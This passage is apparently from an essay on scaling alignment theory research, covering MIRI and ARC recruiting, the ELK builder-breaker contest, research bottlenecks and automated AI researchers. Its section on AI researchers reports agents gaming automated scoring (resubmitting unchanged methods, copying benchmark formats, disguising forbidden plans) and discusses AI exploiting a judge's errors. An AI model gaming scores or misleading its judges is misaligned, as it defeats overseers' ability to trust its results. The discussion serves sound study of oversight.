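MIRI was also trying to grow in 2018. Its new research directions relied on software as well as mathematics, so MIRI (2018) sought engineers as good as a high-end Google programmer, but didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. It told engineers that they would get clear feedback, because a program either passes the language's automatic checks or doesn't, and a proof either works or doesn't.

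In effect, MIRI was trying to split deconfusion into a part that needs research taste and a part that mainly needs technical skill. If this had worked well, many more people could have contributed. Engineers could have learned from quick, accurate feedback while a few senior researchers chose the concepts.

MIRI looked for engineers partly through four-and-a-half-day workshops, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with MIRI's recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably good enough for MIRI to hire. For mathematicians, MIRI had a summer programme with 30 fellows that year, and it also took six interns. It hired much more slowly for its older, more mathematical research, generally choosing people it had got to know through online forums, local groups, visits and events. Like ARC's visits, this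 let researchers spend time with candidates before deciding.

In 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019. By late November 2018, it had gained two and still thought that ten was achievable but ambitious. Shlegeris predicted that month that MIRI would probably hire about ten engineers over the following year. A year later he put the number at around five. Recruiting had convinced him that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he had first thought.

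MIRI's annual spending rose from $2.1 million to about $3.5 million between 2017 and 2018, so money wasn't the main obstacle to hiring. Some strong candidates also chose other work. Shlegeris described one person who didn't want to leave a comfortable, well-paid job, and another who thought AGI was too far away for AI safety to feel urgent. When an organisation wants so few people, such choices can stop it from growing even if it has a good test and plenty of money.

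### Learning from unpublished work

MIRI made recruiting harder in 2018 by deciding to keep most new results private by default. Its researchers had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might help someone build a more capable AI, and they thought more freely when they could decide later whether to publish. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He thought alignment researchers could wait for the finished theory, just as physicists could ignore Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations.

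This is a good argument about people who want to use a finished concept, but people who want to learn how to make concepts need something more like the notebooks. They need to see which definitions looked promising, how each one failed, and why the researchers kept going or gave up. Students of research taste lack these worked examples, and the policy kept them inside MIRI.

The first drawback MIRI lists for the policy is that it makes new researchers harder to attract and evaluate. When an organisation publishes less, outsiders have fewer chances to try working with it and find out whether the collaboration suits both sides. Shlegeris was concerned that the most engaged outsiders would find it harder to contribute, but he was not very worried about losing criticism from casual readers.

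Applicants had a similar problem in judging MIRI. They couldn't examine the research they would be joining, so MIRI suggested that they go by its published work, since anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new directions either. That is a reasonable test of shared taste, but it doesn't help an applicant decide whether the new work is good. Someone considering ARC at the start of 2022 could read the ELK report, try to break a few schemes and decide after a couple of weekends whether they liked the work and respected its standard.

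### What ARC and MIRI do now

Neither organisation still offers newcomers what it did then. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the new research directions had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its remaining agent foundations researchers left. A newcomer who wants to do deconfusion research can no longer plan on joining MIRI, which gave the work its name.

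ARC still does theory, but it has moved from informal stories about training to formal explanations of how neural networks behave. It has described this as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification. According to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, MATS's description of its ARC mentorship, newcomers might develop algorithms that estimate a network's average output from its structure, or look for counterexamples to algorithms that others have proposed.

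An invented example shows how this differs from the ELK game. A small network has two inner units, each on for half of all inputs, and outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The builder proposes an algorithm that treats the units as independent, so it estimates the average output as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The breaker describes a network in which the second unit copies the first. The units are then on together for half of all inputs, so the true average is 1/2 and the algorithm is wrong.

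A beginner can run the network to check whether this counterexample is real, without asking an expert. They usually can't do that with a story about a superhuman AI. But they need more mathematics than an ELK entrant did, and it's harder to understand why the problem matters, because it takes a longer argument to explain how estimating averages would stop an AI deceiving people.

### Who would judge the work?

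Even if organisations could pick good people reliably, they would need time to assess their work. ARC had to judge 197 proposals in the ELK contest. Suppose an expert needs roughly one to three hours to read a proposal, look for a counterexample, discuss it with a colleague and write a reply. The whole contest would then take about 200 to 600 hours. Two researchers working on nothing else for 40 hours a week would need between two and a half and seven and a half weeks.

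The true figure may be lower, because ARC found that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and an expert can answer a familiar idea quickly. Later contests could save more time by publishing the usual objections, as ARC did. But as entrants learn to avoid those objections, a higher proportion of the entries will be difficult to judge. At two hours each, 2,000 proposals would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work.

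Alignment theory can take on more people without overloading the researchers who judge their work if some of the newcomers become judges themselves. This is easier in builder-breaker practice than in deconfusion research. Someone who has worked through a hundred ELK proposals can probably screen the next hundred for known failures and refer only the new ideas to a senior researcher. Nobody has a comparable list of known failures for new definitions of agency, so a junior judge would have to refer most of them.

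### Can people work on separate parts?

Adding people helps only if they can work in parallel. MIRI suspected in 2018 that stating the alignment problem precisely would be "a serial challenge", because researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. Similarly, no number of astronomers could have written a calculus-based theory of planetary orbits before someone invented calculus.

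Steps that people must take in order can greatly limit how much hiring speeds up research. Suppose ten people need ten years to solve a problem, and half of that time goes to such steps. A hundred people would still need five years for those steps, plus half a year for the rest. A thousand people would still need more than five years in total. If only a tenth of the time went to ordered steps, a hundred people could finish in under two years.

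New people could also help by trying different routes to the same step. If each researcher independently had a 1% chance of finding the right concept, ten researchers would have about a 10% chance and a hundred would have about a 63% chance. But they would have to try different things. So many ELK entrants converged on the same approaches that the hundredth probably added much less than the first. A group who all learned theory from one popular exercise may therefore be less useful in a search than a group of the same size who learned it in different ways.

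Builder-breaker work is probably easier to divide among people than deconfusion, at least for a while. Several breakers can attack one scheme from different directions, and several builders can repair it in different ways. But if Demski is right that the players eventually get stuck on words such as "agent" and "optimisation", they will all need the same few definitions before they can continue.

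### Jobs

Training programmes can turn out theorists faster than theory organisations can employ them. In early 2022, ARC wanted to hire one or two researchers, while its contest received 197 proposals. ARC had paused hiring again by January 2024, expecting to reopen later that year, and paused once more in 2025. In summer 2026, MATS alone made offers to at least 36 people interested in theory, though some of them had also applied for empirical work. A few small organisations can't hire that many people every few months.

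Some of those trained will find work in universities or in interpretability teams at AI companies. Others may get grants to work independently, without colleagues who could tell them when an idea is wrong. Donors could pay for more posts, but they also find it hard to judge the work. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that plenty of money and talent was available to help with AI risk, but that it was hard to use well because nobody knew what sort of clearly defined research would be useful. He hoped theory would supply that knowledge. If he was right, a shortage of good theory limits the number of theory jobs, and hiring more people before anyone can judge their work wouldn't remove that limit.

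### Lists of precise problems

One way around these limits is to state problems clearly enough that people can work on them from their current positions. ARC has done this on a small scale by offering prizes, listed on the Alignment Forum, for problems about matrix completion. Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers so that the whole table has some required property. A mathematician can attempt such a problem without having an opinion about AI.

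The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried something broader with its Alignment Project. *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, divides its subject into dozens of questions. It separates those with an existing literature from those on which AISI knows of no previous work, so a beginner can choose whether to build on earlier research or take up a new question. One of the new questions is how quickly a model loses its safety constraints during further training, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate.

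Other questions come from the limits of existing proofs. In debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. Some results show that an AI trained this way will be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000 and the AI answers a million questions a day, it could still be dishonest 100 times a day, and an AI that wanted to cause harm might need only one of those times. AISI asks whether developers can restrict what the system can do in those remaining cases. This question closely resembles a breaker's objection, but a specialist in learning theory could work on it without knowing the ELK game.

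Lists like this help most with jobs, because a university can employ the person who answers the question. They also leave alignment experts with less to review, since any competent reviewer in the relevant field can check a proof. An alignment expert still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the systems people are worried about, because the reviewer may not be able to.

The list also includes some deconfusion. AISI asks whether researchers can define a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal different from the one it was trained on. To measure this, they first have to say what it means for a network to have a goal, which is the kind of question Demski expects breakers to end up with. A newcomer could mistake defining this sign for the same sort of task as proving a limit on forgetting, because the two appear in similar lists. A proof would clearly finish the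 forgetting task, but a proposed definition could seem successful until somebody found a network that it misclassified.

### AI systems as researchers

If too few people can do the work or judge it, AI systems might do some of both. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tests this on ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

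For each failure, five AI agents read a survey of earlier methods, proposed new ones and wrote the code. A method could train a small language model for about half an hour. Software then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to keep trying for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. This prevents an agent from scoring well by fixing one narrow symptom.

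The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers had addressed, taking 6.4 hours on average.

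The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could learn from about 150 attempts per failure while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found no clear difference. This second result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that on problems with a good automatic score, experienced researchers' sense of where to begin may already be worth little.

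Chen and colleagues give ELK as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, and warn that their results may not carry over to such tasks. The agents succeeded by trying many things and keeping whatever scored best. ELK has no score, so a person would have to judge each attempt. At two hours per proposal, a judge would need 300 hours to review 150 proposals, which the agents might produce in two days.

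Searching through many proposals also makes a judge's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose an expert wrongly accepts 2% of unsound schemes. If a student submits one unsound scheme, the expert will probably catch it. If an AI submits 150, the expert will accept about three on average, and the chance of accepting at least one is about 95%. An AI that learned from the expert's verdicts could raise the error rate further by getting better at writing schemes that this expert accepts. It would then resemble the human simulator in ELK, which learns to report whatever people will believe.

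Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even though scoring was automatic. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Software detected the cheating by checking the agents' code and records of their reasoning. A judge of conceptual work would have to notice misleading arguments, which is harder than detecting an identical resubmission.

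AI critics look more promising than AI judges, at least for now. A breaker that suggests 20 possible counterexamples is useful even if 19 are bad, as long as the builder can discard those quickly. Software could discard the bad ones for the network with two inner units, and ARC's move towards mathematical problems makes this kind of help more practical. For a new concept of agency, an AI could search for awkward cases and check proofs, but a person would still have to decide whether the concept was worth having.

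This changes what a newcomer should train for. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for methods that score well, and people refine the results. Building a benchmark for deception means deciding what counts as deception, which is partly a deconfusion problem. A beginner who learns only to improve a given score is practising the part of the job that AI agents can already do for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received.

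### Do legible problems draw people away?

Many people who care about deconfusion worry that as alignment theory grows, its new researchers will work on the wrong problems. Newcomers choose problems where they can show progress, employers hire those who have shown it, and funders pay for more of the same. The people hired then mentor and judge the next group. After several rounds, the field may be large and productive while hardly anyone works on the questions that decide whether AI is safe.

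MIRI saw signs of this in 2018, when it complained that many researchers were choosing technical problems partly to attract others to the field. In tsvibt's experience, people working on the hardest parts of alignment struggle to find jobs, which supports the same worry. An employer that asks for a track record others can judge will tend to prefer people with legible results, even if it values deconfusion.

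Karnofsky's reason to favour legible work anyway was that alignment theory has no natural way to reveal which insights matter, so people can easily spend years writing down ideas that only seem important. He liked ARC's method partly because it called for concrete proposals and counterexamples every day. A researcher who avoids legible problems isn't necessarily working on important ones, and may take much longer to find out. ARC's founders also chose ELK after years of thinking about alignment, so a problem with clear rules isn't always trivial.

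The objection also assumes that the people who take up legible problems would otherwise have done something harder. Suppose a new problem list attracts 100 people and draws five of them away from work on basic concepts (these numbers are invented). If ten of the other 95 later move on to basic concepts, the field has a net gain of five conceptual researchers, but if only two do, it has a net loss of three. Hilton started with the ELK contest and now helps lead a more abstract programme at ARC, but he is one person with an unusual background.

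Nobody has tracked enough newcomers to say which case is more realistic. The result probably depends more on whether anyone will employ people after they leave their first problem than on what that problem is. In 2018, MIRI offered to fund or find funding for any deep and truly new idea in alignment, even outside its own agenda. Such an offer lets a successful breaker risk a year on a concept without first having to produce a result that others can easily assess.
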